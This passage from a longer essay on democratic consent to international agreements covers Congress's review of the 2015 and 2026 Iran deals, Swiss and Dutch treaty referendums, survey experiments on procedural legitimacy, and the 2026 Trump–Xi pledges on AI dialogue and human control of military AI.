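In the end Obama did not need a veto. On 10 September, all 54 Republican senators and four Democrats voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, and 42 senators voted against. Ending debate takes 60 votes, so the Senate could not vote on the resolution itself. Two more attempts to end debate failed by 56 to 42.

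On 10 September 2015, the House voted 245 to 186 that Obama had not sent Congress everything the act required, because arrangements between Iran and the inspectors remained confidential. The next day, House Republicans brought up a bill to approve the deal, which forced the deal's supporters to vote for it openly, and the House rejected the bill 269 to 162. The House also voted 247 to 186 to suspend Obama's power to lift the sanctions until he left office. The Senate adopted neither the finding about the missing documents nor the suspension, and the deal went ahead.

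Iran's parliament approved the deal that October by 161 votes to 59, while Obama never got a vote in favor from Congress. But Iranian voters can choose only among candidates whom an unelected council has accepted, so the parliament's vote is weak evidence of what Iranians wanted.

### The withdrawal of 2018

The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was justified. Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, certified twice and then refused in October 2017. His refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore the sanctions under fast procedures that the Senate minority could not block. Republicans controlled both houses, but Congress did not restore the sanctions.

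On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal on his own authority, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. All the sanctions were back by November. The senators had warned of such a withdrawal a little over three years earlier. Congress had neither approved the deal nor voted on leaving it, and its law on how a president could enter a nuclear deal did not require him to consult anyone before withdrawing.

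### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil. A ceasefire followed in April. When Trump announced a deal on 14 June, members of Congress did not have the text and heard conflicting accounts from American and Iranian officials. Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Thom Tillis: "if it's a secret deal, then how can I take it seriously."

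Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump signed the memorandum at Versailles on 17 June, Iran's president Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran, and the United States released the text the same day, ending a brief period of secrecy. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said he had allowed Iran to sign despite having a "different view" of the terms.

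The 2015 deal was about 159 pages long with its annexes, and the 2026 memorandum was three. *Iran war* (Burke and Tamsut, 2026) summarizes the memorandum's 14 points. The United States, Iran and their allies declared a permanent end to the fighting. The United States would lift its naval blockade within 30 days, and Iran would let commercial ships through the strait without charge for 60 days. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to dilute its highly enriched uranium under international supervision, by a method the two sides would settle later. Until they reached a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear program as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

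The negotiators gave themselves 60 days to reach that final deal, under which the United States would end all its sanctions. With its partners, it would also develop a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran. The Treasury, however, would let Iran sell oil as soon as the presidents had signed. Talks on the remaining points would start only after the parties had begun to carry out their promises on the fighting, the blockade, shipping, oil sales and Iran's frozen funds.

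The drafting left it unclear whether any of this was legally binding. In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, notes that the text uses words such as "undertake," which are common in binding agreements. But it lacks the usual clauses on when it takes effect and how the parties can end it. A senior American official said either side could walk away until they reached a binding deal, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). The State Department has since reported the memorandum to Congress as a nonbinding instrument.

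### Whether the review act applied

Trump seemed glad to involve Congress. Misztal quotes him as saying, "I mean who wouldn't approve it?" Trump sent members the three-page text on 18 June, well within the deadline.

But the administration apparently did not send the other documents the act requires. Kittrie found no sign of the president's certification or the secretary of state's report on verification. Vice President JD Vance had said the deal included "gentlemen's agreements," some oral, and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly mentioned a side letter inviting inspectors to Iran's nuclear sites. Congress does not seem to have received these either. On 22 June, four days into the 30-day review, the Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August.

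The administration appears to have relied on a Justice Department opinion that at least part of the act did not apply. By July it had not shown the opinion to Congress or the public. Before the text came out, the Congressional Research Service had suggested that a promise to negotiate about enrichment later, an "agreement to agree," might relate too loosely to Iran's nuclear program for the act to apply. This argument might have worked for a simple ceasefire, but it doesn't fit a text in which Iran agreed to freeze its nuclear program and the United States agreed to waive oil sanctions immediately.

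The department may instead have argued that Congress cannot delay a president who is ending a war. That argument would be weak, because the act delays only relief from sanctions that Congress imposed. It would not have stopped Trump from ending the attacks or lifting the blockade. Kittrie and the legal scholar Duncan Hollis disagree about policy toward Iran, but they agree in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that the administration had to follow the act or explain why it did not apply.

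Bridgeman also thought the act clearly applied, but she wanted Congress to repeal it. She thought the required delay made Trump choose between breaking the law and endangering the ceasefire, and that Congress had not foreseen a nuclear agreement that was also a peace agreement. This is the argument from speed again, and it has some force, since Iran might not have reopened the strait in return for a promise to waive sanctions a month later.

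However, the act already allows for urgency, because Congress can end the waiting period by approving the agreement. Trump's party controlled both houses, and he could have asked for a vote the week he signed. He would have needed some Democrats to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and several had said they wanted the war over on almost any terms. Chris Murphy, for example, called the reported terms a surrender but said he would support the agreement.

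### What Congress did, and how the memorandum stands

Many Republicans disliked the memorandum. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they objected especially to the $300 billion for reconstruction, and compared it with the $1.7 billion the Obama administration refunded to Iran. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told PBS he did not think Iran was entitled to any sanctions relief. Senate majority leader John Thune expected some kind of vote on a deal.

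Congress does not seem to have voted on the memorandum itself, but it did vote on the war. On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 to pass a House resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the fighting (Hürriyet Daily News, *US Congress passes symbolic Iran war rebuke to Trump*). Resolutions of this kind do not go to the president for signature, and since *Chadha* they probably cannot bind him. *House Passes Measure To Constrain Trump On Iran* (Scott, 2026) reports that the Senate reversed itself the next day after Trump criticized the vote. In July the House passed another such resolution by 214 to 208, and the Senate rejected a similar one by 49 to 47.

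By then the deal had largely collapsed. In late June the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. After further attacks and American strikes, Trump said on 8 July that the deal was "over." The Treasury also reversed its relief for Iranian oil that month (Alpert, 2026, *Expert Q&A*). If the Treasury had waited the full 30 days, it could not have licensed any sales before 18 July. The deal lasted three weeks, so the United States would have made no concessions on oil.

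Neither government formally withdrew from the memorandum. On 10 July Trump notified Congress that the United States was at war with Iran again, and the next day Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, cited the memorandum in talks about shipping, according to Alhurra's *Declared Dead, Never Buried* (2026). The 60 days for negotiating a final deal ran out on 17 August. Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that on 5 December Araghchi said the memorandum still contained Iran's demands and was an "available basis" for negotiations. The strait was still closed. So the memorandum no longer restrains either side, although the two governments may yet use it as a draft.

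### Approving a deal and failing to stop it

Ponsonby said in 1924 that the absence of disapproval could count as approval. The 2015 deal is a hard case for that idea because a majority of each house of Congress studied the text for weeks and voted against it. Although Congress failed to stop the deal, Obama could not claim that it had agreed.

Obama's supporters could also argue that Congress had consented to a procedure under which a minority was enough to save the deal. Nearly every member had voted for the review act in May 2015, knowing that a president could veto a resolution of disapproval. This is a fair answer to the charge that the outcome was a trick. But many members voted for the act because the alternative was no review at all, so their votes did not amount to approval of any deal that survived the review.

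Votes under such a procedure are also hard to interpret. Misztal observes that members could vote against the 2026 memorandum, and so for a return to war, knowing that war would not actually follow. Some of the 58 senators in 2015 may have felt similarly free to oppose a deal they knew would survive. The 1796 votes to fund the Jay Treaty are hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because some members approved money for a treaty they disliked. Members can best show what they think of a commitment when their votes decide whether it takes effect.

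Misztal wants Congress to treat any nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, or at least to require its approval before sanctions waivers begin. Treating a deal as a treaty would let a third of the Senate block it even if most legislators supported it. Requiring approval of waivers is more promising if Congress also guarantees each house a prompt majority vote that nobody can filibuster, as it has done for trade agreements, so that neither side can win by stalling.

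The 2015 deal would almost certainly have failed that test, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the deal was good. It removed most of Iran's enriched uranium without a war, and there have been two wars since. If legitimacy comes from results, Obama may well have been right to go ahead. But he left the deal with many opponents and no vote approving it, and the next president could end it with little political damage.

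### How long treaties and executive agreements last

The 47 senators assumed that a promise Congress had approved would last longer. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko tested a version of this assumption in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), comparing how long American treaties and executive agreements from 1982 to 2012 stayed in force. He used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. An agreement still in force when the data stop counts as having lasted at least until then, so recent agreements don't look short-lived just because they are new.

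Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, even after accounting for differences such as subject matter. He concluded that the two forms are not interchangeable and that giving up treaties would deprive the United States of a way to make more credible promises. A president who makes the effort to win over 67 senators shows the other country that he and many other American politicians are serious.

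Nyarko's finding doesn't prove that a Senate vote makes a promise last. Presidents may choose the treaty form for promises they already expect to keep for decades, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. An agreement can also remain in force while one side ignores it. Nyarko studied binding agreements, so his results apply only indirectly to either Iran deal. Senate approval also doesn't guarantee that a promise will last. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate.

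Near-unanimous Republican opposition more likely explains both the 2015 deal's weak form and its early end. That opposition made a treaty impossible and made withdrawal likely once a Republican won the presidency. If 21 Republican senators had supported a treaty, Trump would have found it harder to denounce. But they would have supported it because they liked the terms, and calling the same deal a treaty would not have changed their minds.

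### The rights of later electorates

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that the earth belongs "to the living" and that one generation has no right to bind another. Using life expectancy tables, he calculated that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, so constitutions, laws and public debts should expire by then. Madison answered that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as the American Revolution, and that those generations can fairly inherit the costs. He also thought that government would hardly work if every law had an expiry date, and that people tacitly accept laws they do not repeal.

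Jefferson's rule would have allowed the main promises of 2015, most of which ran for 10 or 15 years. It would also have allowed the French alliance, which was 15 years old when he defended it in 1793. His argument is about people who had no chance to take part in a decision. Most Americans who could vote in 2018 could also have voted in 2012, when Obama won reelection, so the argument for letting them leave the deal rests on their right to change their minds.

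Voters' right to change policy by electing a new president is important, and a nonbinding deal protects it. Trump told voters in 2016 that he opposed the deal, and he won. If Obama had been able to bind his successor for 15 years without a vote in Congress, one election would have had far more influence over Iran policy than the next three.

However, Trump's power to withdraw from the deal on his own protected his freedom more directly than the voters'. In a CNN poll shortly before he withdrew, 63 percent of Americans said the country should stay in the deal and 29 percent said it should leave. He had won the election on many other issues, and Congress had just passed up an easy chance to restore the sanctions. The argument that an election does not authorize every promise a president makes also applies to his decision to break one.

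Withdrawal can also limit the choices of later voters. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits it had accepted, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Joe Biden had campaigned on returning to the deal, but his negotiators could not regain the position Trump had given up. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and Biden's officials said they could not give one. Americans who had voted for Biden partly because he promised to return to the deal lost a choice they would have had if the United States had stayed in it.

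Other countries may also demand more in return for promises they expect to be brief. The 2026 memorandum offered more sanctions relief than the 2015 deal, some of it immediately, while most of Iran's nuclear concessions were still to be negotiated. It also provided for a binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal. These are sensible demands for a government that has seen one American president cancel another's promise. But the closed strait also gave Iran considerable bargaining power, so it is hard to say how much distrust contributed to these terms.

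On balance, letting presidents leave a commitment easily is a good safeguard when one person made it, but a poor substitute for asking the legislature at the start. A president who wants a promise to outlast him should have to win a vote for it, and his successor should then need a vote to leave. Congress made such a rule for one treaty in December 2023, when it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without either the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

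## Treaties put to voters, and what surveys say about procedure

In most democracies, citizens have a say on treaties only through the representatives who vote on them. Swiss voters can reject a treaty even after their parliament has approved it. Dutch voters briefly had a weaker right of the same kind, and in 2016 they used it against an agreement between the European Union and Ukraine. These votes show some of the benefits and drawbacks of direct consent. Researchers have also run experiments to find out how much citizens care about how a government reaches a decision.

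### The Gotthard treaty and the Vaud initiative

Germany and Italy had helped pay for the railway tunnel under the Gotthard, which benefited them directly. In a treaty published in 1909, they gave up any claim to repayment, and Switzerland granted them most-favored-nation rights and some control over the railway's rates. Rielle (2010), in *Eine Volksinitiative demokratisiert die Schweizer Aussenpolitik*, explains that these concessions conflicted with the Swiss policy of nationalizing the railways and caused particular anger in the French-speaking west. Parliament approved the treaty despite widespread protests and a petition against it.

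The Gotthard treaty was not an executive commitment, since the legislature had voted on it. The protesters complained that their representatives had agreed to something the people would have refused. In 1913 a committee from the canton of Vaud submitted a popular initiative, a proposal to amend the constitution that goes to a national vote if enough citizens sign it.

The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member executive, opposed the initiative in 1914 because it thought popular votes on treaties would endanger the country's position abroad. It remarked that democracy sometimes has to stop at the necessities of life. The war delayed the matter, and by 1919 the Federal Council had accepted the principle. It told parliament that asking the people to approve long-term treaties was a logical development of democratic law, and that it would rather lose a popular vote than burden the country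 with a treaty that met fierce opposition. But it wanted its own version, which would have covered all alliances and allowed no popular vote in an emergency. Parliament preferred the original. The lower house, the National Council, supported it unanimously, while the Council of States, in which the cantons have seats, supported it only by its president's casting vote.

The initiative let 30,000 voters or eight cantons demand a vote on any treaty that had no time limit or ran for more than 15 years. Supporters hoped to end what they called the Federal Council's "secret diplomacy." Opponents replied that chauvinist slogans would decide the results and that foreign policy was too complicated to explain to voters, much as Lippmann would soon argue in the United States. On 30 January 1921 the initiative passed with 71.4 percent of the vote, and only the cantons of Uri and Thurgau rejected it.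 In Geneva 98.7 percent voted yes. Turnout was 63 percent, according to Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums.

The 15-year limit dealt fairly well with the argument that governments need to act quickly. In a crisis, the government could conclude a short-term treaty without waiting for voters, while longer commitments could be put to a referendum. Duration is an imperfect test, though, because a short-term agreement to dismantle weapons can be much harder to undo than a long-term one on customs duties.

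Voters used their new power in February 1923, when about four in five rejected a convention with France that would have replaced the old duty-free zones around Geneva. France moved its customs posts to the border anyway, but Switzerland took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which ruled in its favor in 1932. The quarrel lasted for years, but the refusal did not wreck relations between the two countries, contrary to what opponents of the initiative might have predicted.

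### Which treaties Swiss voters can stop

The Swiss have since replaced the test of duration with one based mainly on content. *Faktenblatt Referendum* (Parlamentsdienste, 2024), a factsheet from the Swiss parliament's staff, sets out the current rules. Voters can demand an "optional" referendum on a treaty if it has no time limit and no exit clause, if it takes Switzerland into an international organization, or if it contains important legislative provisions or needs a federal statute to carry it out. They have 100 days after official publication to collect 50,000 signatures. Eight cantons can also demand a vote. A simple majority of those voting decides.

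A "mandatory" referendum requires no signatures. Switzerland must hold one to join an organization for collective security, such as a military alliance, or a supranational community, such as the European Union. Approval requires a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, with six of the 26 cantons counting as half a vote each.

The constitution gives examples of "important" legislative provisions but no complete definition, and leaves parliament to decide which provisions qualify. That is better than leaving the decision to the executive, which wants its treaty to survive, but a parliament that has just approved a treaty may also want it to survive.

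Ponsonby's idea that silence can count as approval is more convincing in Switzerland than it was in Britain. British members of Parliament depended on ministers to find time for a debate, whereas Swiss opponents of a treaty can force a vote without the government's cooperation by collecting enough signatures in 100 days. If nobody does so, it is reasonable to infer that few people object strongly, at least where the text is public and someone has the money and volunteers to run a campaign.

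The Swiss system leaves a large gap for executive commitments, because acts of the Federal Council are not open to referendum. Parliament can also approve minor treaties by a type of decree that is not open to referendum. Voters therefore have the most control over the treaties that parliament already scrutinizes most. Switzerland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI in 2023 without a popular vote, and it could sign a more consequential memorandum in the same way.

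Voters have not always wanted more control, either. In 2012, 75.3 percent of them rejected campaigners' proposal for a mandatory referendum on every treaty with important legislative provisions. They apparently thought a right to intervene was enough.

### One majority or two for the European agreements

Switzerland is not in the European Union and trades with it under a set of separate agreements. A new package, known as Bilaterals III, would update existing agreements, such as those on free movement, transport and agriculture, and add others on electricity, health and food safety. It would also create a way to settle disputes and to adapt the agreements as European law changes.

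The Federal Council wants an optional referendum on the Switzerland–EU package. Its *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026) argues that the constitution does not require a double majority, because the package takes Switzerland into neither a collective security organization nor a supranational community. Parliament has required a double majority for treaties three times without an express constitutional rule. One of these treaties was the agreement to join the European Economic Area, which voters narrowly rejected in December 1992 on a turnout of almost 79 percent. The Federal Council accepts such exceptions for treaties that affect the constitutional order or fundamentally change foreign policy, but says this package does neither.

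The case for a double majority depends partly on immigration. In 2014 voters adopted a constitutional article that requires Switzerland to manage immigration by itself and forbids new treaties that conflict with it. Like the war clause in the Act of Settlement, the article limits future commitments. According to Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords*, a committee of the Council of States saw a contradiction between this article and the extension of free movement. It proposed writing an exception into the constitution, which would require a double majority. This reasoning is sound if the contradiction is real, because changing the constitution by treaty should not be easier than amending it.

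The contradiction looks small. The Federal Council's *‘Constitutional amendment concerning Bilaterals III’ parliamentary initiative* (2026) states that the only new rights to family reunification concern relatives of registered partners. Such relatives received between 100 and 160 residence permits a year from 2012 to 2021. Switzerland would also have to consent separately to each new European law on free movement. But if it refused a law it had agreed to adopt, an arbitration panel could find a breach, and the European Union could then take proportionate measures. Voters would keep the right to refuse, but at the time of the referendum, in 2027 at the earliest, they could not know what measures a refusal would bring.

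The choice of rule could also decide the result. The Swiss People's Party, which generally resists deals with the European Union, wants approval to require a majority of cantons as well as voters. Le News' *Swiss government favours simple majority vote on EU deal* (2025) reports that the party sees the government's preference for a simple majority as an attempt to improve the deal's chances. Political scientist Adrian Vatter told Swiss television that the cantonal majority "is not about democracy" but about protecting small, more conservative cantons. According to Swissinfo, a vote in Appenzell counts 40 times as much as one in Zurich.

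Vatter's distinction is useful, though a federal state may have good reasons to protect its smaller members when a change is permanent. The US Senate similarly protects small states. But if legitimacy comes from individuals having a say, as Christiano argues, the cantonal majority needs a justification beyond the claim that more approval is always better, because it gives some citizens a much larger say than others.

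In September the Council of States chose the double majority (Le News, *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal*, 2026). In November one National Council committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum, and another voted 15 to 10 for an optional one (Le News, *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote*, 2026). The full National Council has set aside six days for the package in a session that ends on 18 December.

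The Federal Council has divided the package into four decrees, so voters could, for example, accept the main agreements and reject the one on electricity. Each decree also includes the Swiss laws needed to carry it out. This avoids the problem the House of Representatives faced in 1796, when it had to decide whether to fund a treaty that already bound the country. But a voter who likes an agreement and dislikes the accompanying law has to accept or reject both.

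### The Dutch vote on Ukraine

Under a Dutch law that took effect in July 2015, 300,000 voters could demand an advisory referendum on most newly passed acts, including acts approving treaties. A campaign linked to the satirical website GeenStijl collected more than 427,000 valid signatures against the act approving the European Union's association agreement with Ukraine. The agreement covered trade and political cooperation, and both houses of the Dutch parliament had already approved it.

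On 6 April 2016, 61 percent of voters rejected the agreement and 38 percent supported it. Turnout was 32.3 percent, just above the 30 percent the law required for a valid result. The vote did not bind the government, but the government had to propose a new law either repealing the approval or bringing it into force.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte did not want to abandon the agreement, which every other member state had ratified. In December 2016 he got the other heads of government to confirm in a binding decision that the agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate for membership, require member states to defend it or take on new financial obligations to it, or give Ukrainians the right to live and work in the European Union. The text stayed the same. The Dutch parliament approved the agreement again in 2017, and it took effect that September.

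The decision answered some of the objections opponents had raised during the campaign, and parliament was legally free to overrule an advisory vote. But voters had been asked only about the agreement itself, and never whether the decision's interpretation of it was enough. The assurance about membership was only that this agreement did not make Ukraine a candidate. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, European leaders made Ukraine one by a separate decision.

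Rutte's next coalition repealed the referendum law in July 2018. Voters had used it only once more, narrowly rejecting a law on the intelligence services that March. The repeal act prevented a referendum on the repeal.

### Turnout, motives and other countries

Low turnout is a fair objection to the Dutch result. About a fifth of the electorate voted No, while about three quarters had voted in the election for the house that first approved the agreement. But voters had not elected that house to decide about Ukraine, so the higher turnout does not prove that more people supported the agreement.

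The 30 percent turnout threshold made the result harder to interpret. Supporters of the agreement could vote yes, or stay at home in the hope that low turnout would make the referendum invalid. If enough yes voters had stayed at home, it would have been. In December 2018 a Dutch state commission recommended that a binding referendum should defeat a law only if a majority voted against it and that majority included at least a third of the electorate. Abstaining would then have no advantage over voting yes. The 2016 result would not have met that test.

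There was also some evidence that people were voting on questions other than the agreement. Members of a citizens' committee behind the campaign told the newspaper NRC shortly before the vote that they did not care about Ukraine and wanted to strain Dutch relations with the European Union. Ordinary voters may have had different motives. In surveys, opponents most often cited corruption in Ukraine, which was relevant to the agreement. Motives are even more mixed in general elections, so someone who thinks that a referendum with mixed motives cannot reject a treaty should be at least as doubtful that an election can authorize one.

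The most serious objection is that one electorate can block many countries. About 2.5 million Dutch people voted against an agreement covering Ukraine and a European Union of more than 500 million people, most of whom had no vote. But the Netherlands had this power because every member state had to ratify the agreement, and a parliament could have used it too. In October 2016, the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the European Union's trade agreement with Canada. Governments can limit the damage by dividing an agreement so that each part needs consent only from those with authority over it, or by letting willing countries go ahead. Much of the Ukraine agreement was already being applied provisionally when the Dutch voted. This protected Ukraine, but it also meant that voters were considering a commitment their country had already begun to carry out in part.

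A direct vote seems best suited to a treaty that will change domestic law for a long time and that a country can reject without preventing others from going ahead. It is poorly suited to a ceasefire or to an agreement whose value depends on every major participant joining quickly.

### Experiments on procedure and results

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same decision and compares their reactions. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg used this method in four countries in different regions. They varied the descriptions of how international economic, security and climate bodies made policy and how well it worked. Both procedure and performance affected whether respondents considered a body legitimate. More aspects of procedure and performance mattered for economic bodies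 than for climate bodies.

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance*, similarly found that involving civil society groups made environmental policymaking more legitimate to survey participants. Unlike legislatures, these groups are unelected, so the finding supports openness more than it supports a vote.

The American researchers Reeves and Rogowski came closer to testing how the public views executive action without a legislature. Their three nationally representative experiments for *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) compared policies that a president achieved alone with the same policies passed by Congress. Respondents judged both the president and the policy more harshly when the president had acted alone. The difference was largest among people who agreed with the president's aims, perhaps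 because opponents already disapproved.

In *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017), Christenson and Kriner used experiments in nationally representative surveys and found that Americans do not instinctively reject unilateral action as a threat to checks and balances. People mostly judged it by whether they supported the president's party and liked the policy. On this view, the public restrains a president only when other politicians persuade it that something is wrong.

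The two results are compatible because people can mildly prefer legislation and still let party loyalty outweigh that preference. Their views also depend on the alternative. A supporter of the 2015 Iran deal might have preferred one approved by Congress, but Kerry had said that a treaty could not pass, so the choice was between an executive commitment and no deal. Surveys that compare unilateral action with a law that did pass will overstate how much the public would care about procedure when faced with that choice.

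*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) supports the more skeptical reading. In many experiments, with both hypothetical and real decisions, getting the outcome they wanted was by far the strongest influence on whether people accepted a decision. Fair procedures also had an effect, but governments could gain little acceptance by changing their procedures.

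Arnesen and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Legitimacy*, asked Norwegians about hypothetical referendums on joining the European Union and varied the turnout, the size of the majority and the result. Respondents were more willing to accept a referendum's authority when turnout was high and the majority was large, but also when their own side had won. By this standard, the low turnout in the Dutch vote was likely to leave the losers unconvinced of its authority.

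These experiments measure whether people believe a commitment is legitimate, not whether it deserves acceptance. They suggest that a president who avoids Congress suffers only slight political damage unless opponents make an issue of it. The damage may be even smaller for foreign commitments, because respondents in an experiment learn how a decision was made, while most Americans never heard of the agreements that the State Department failed to publish.

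A poll cannot settle which procedure is right. If most Swiss told pollsters that a majority of voters should be enough to approve the European agreements, that would be useful evidence of what they would accept, but not of what the constitution requires or whether a small canton has a fair claim to extra protection. People who are content with a procedure may also be the ones it favors. Only men could vote in 1921, when the Swiss gave themselves a say over treaties, and in 1959 two thirds of those voting refused to let women vote in national elections and referendums. Women obtained that right in 1971. For those fifty years, Swiss treaties bound women as much as men, and male voters' satisfaction with the procedure, however high, could not substitute for women's consent.

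## The AI commitments Trump and Xi made in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After each meeting, an official announced a new commitment on artificial intelligence, and no legislature voted on any of the three. The first two were promises to talk and to set up a line for emergencies. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the third limits how the two countries may use AI in war. Neither government has published a text of it.

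### Beijing: a promise to talk

Both governments had reason to discuss AI in May. Anthropic, an American AI company, had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the China analyst Lizzi Lee writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such systems from China while Chinese networks stayed exposed to them. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

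The White House's account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, and a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answering a question at a press briefing, said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither government seems to have published an agreed text, and none of these accounts mentions notice to Congress.

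This commitment needed very little consent. A president can send officials to a meeting without a statute, and a later president can stop sending them. In the meantime, the promise binds only the officials who have to attend. The strongest objection is that an American who relied on the White House's list of results would not have known about the commitment.

Congress might not have been able to stop the talks anyway. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China. The office still took part in talks with Chinese officials, and the Justice Department defended it, arguing that Congress cannot control the president's diplomacy. After the talks were over, Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law.

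### Washington: one agreement in two texts

In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. The talks took place during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. Diplomats and science officials had shaped an earlier round, but trade negotiators were now the main coordinators, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. They are a dependable channel because they meet often. According to the analysis, they were also likely to steer the dialogue toward trade questions such as export controls.

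Each government published its own account of what the leaders agreed in Washington. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Both announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The passages are so similar that negotiators probably agreed on the wording beforehand.

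ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026," while China announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November 2026." "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's text uses "AI" and does not mention any such agreement.

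The disagreement over the name matters somewhat because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. A reader who took the American text literally might think the channel covers far fewer systems than it does, a confusion that a single signed text would have prevented.

Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. Some people had compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in a 1963 memorandum that specified the telegraph circuits. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The Senate voted on neither agreement, and it is hard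 to see what a vote would have added. The 2026 commitment, by contrast, contains no such technical details or duty to notify.

The channel currently binds almost nobody, and a later president could stop answering. Congress could have tried to deny it funding but had little reason to. Congress would, however, have good reason to insist on voting on any duty to report incidents. Private companies run the most capable American models, so the government would need them to disclose failures and security breaches, and might then pass some of that information to China.

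### Whether the dialogue has met

Both texts called the November session the "next" exchange, which implies that the two governments counted the September talks as the first. On 28 September, China still described the dialogue as an "important pathway," according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 11 November, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had said the dialogue was under way. It is unclear whether he meant that officials had held a session or only that the governments had set up the dialogue.

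There seems to be no public account of a November session, and neither government has said that the incident channel is working. Officials may have met privately, since it makes sense to keep talks about hacking quiet. If they did not, the two governments missed the only deadline they had set themselves on AI.

### Shenzhen: a pledge announced on television

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions." He later said that the two sides had agreed that "no major military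 operation" should begin without human involvement.

Bessent's first and last versions are different promises. A rule about any military decision would cover the guns on American warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor may not have time to react. A rule about launching major operations would not cover those guns, and might not cover a drone that picks its own targets once a human commander has ordered the attack. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but not a person approving every shot. Bessent's first version goes well beyond that directive, while his last might not change American practice.

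China has not clearly confirmed any of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control," but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. A fuller Chinese account, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, energy and farm products as areas for cooperation, but it does not mention a military pledge either.

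Xi's remark is weak evidence of a new promise, because Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports that he had said much the same at the White House on 24 September. The remark is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi could favor human control in general without having promised anything about his army.

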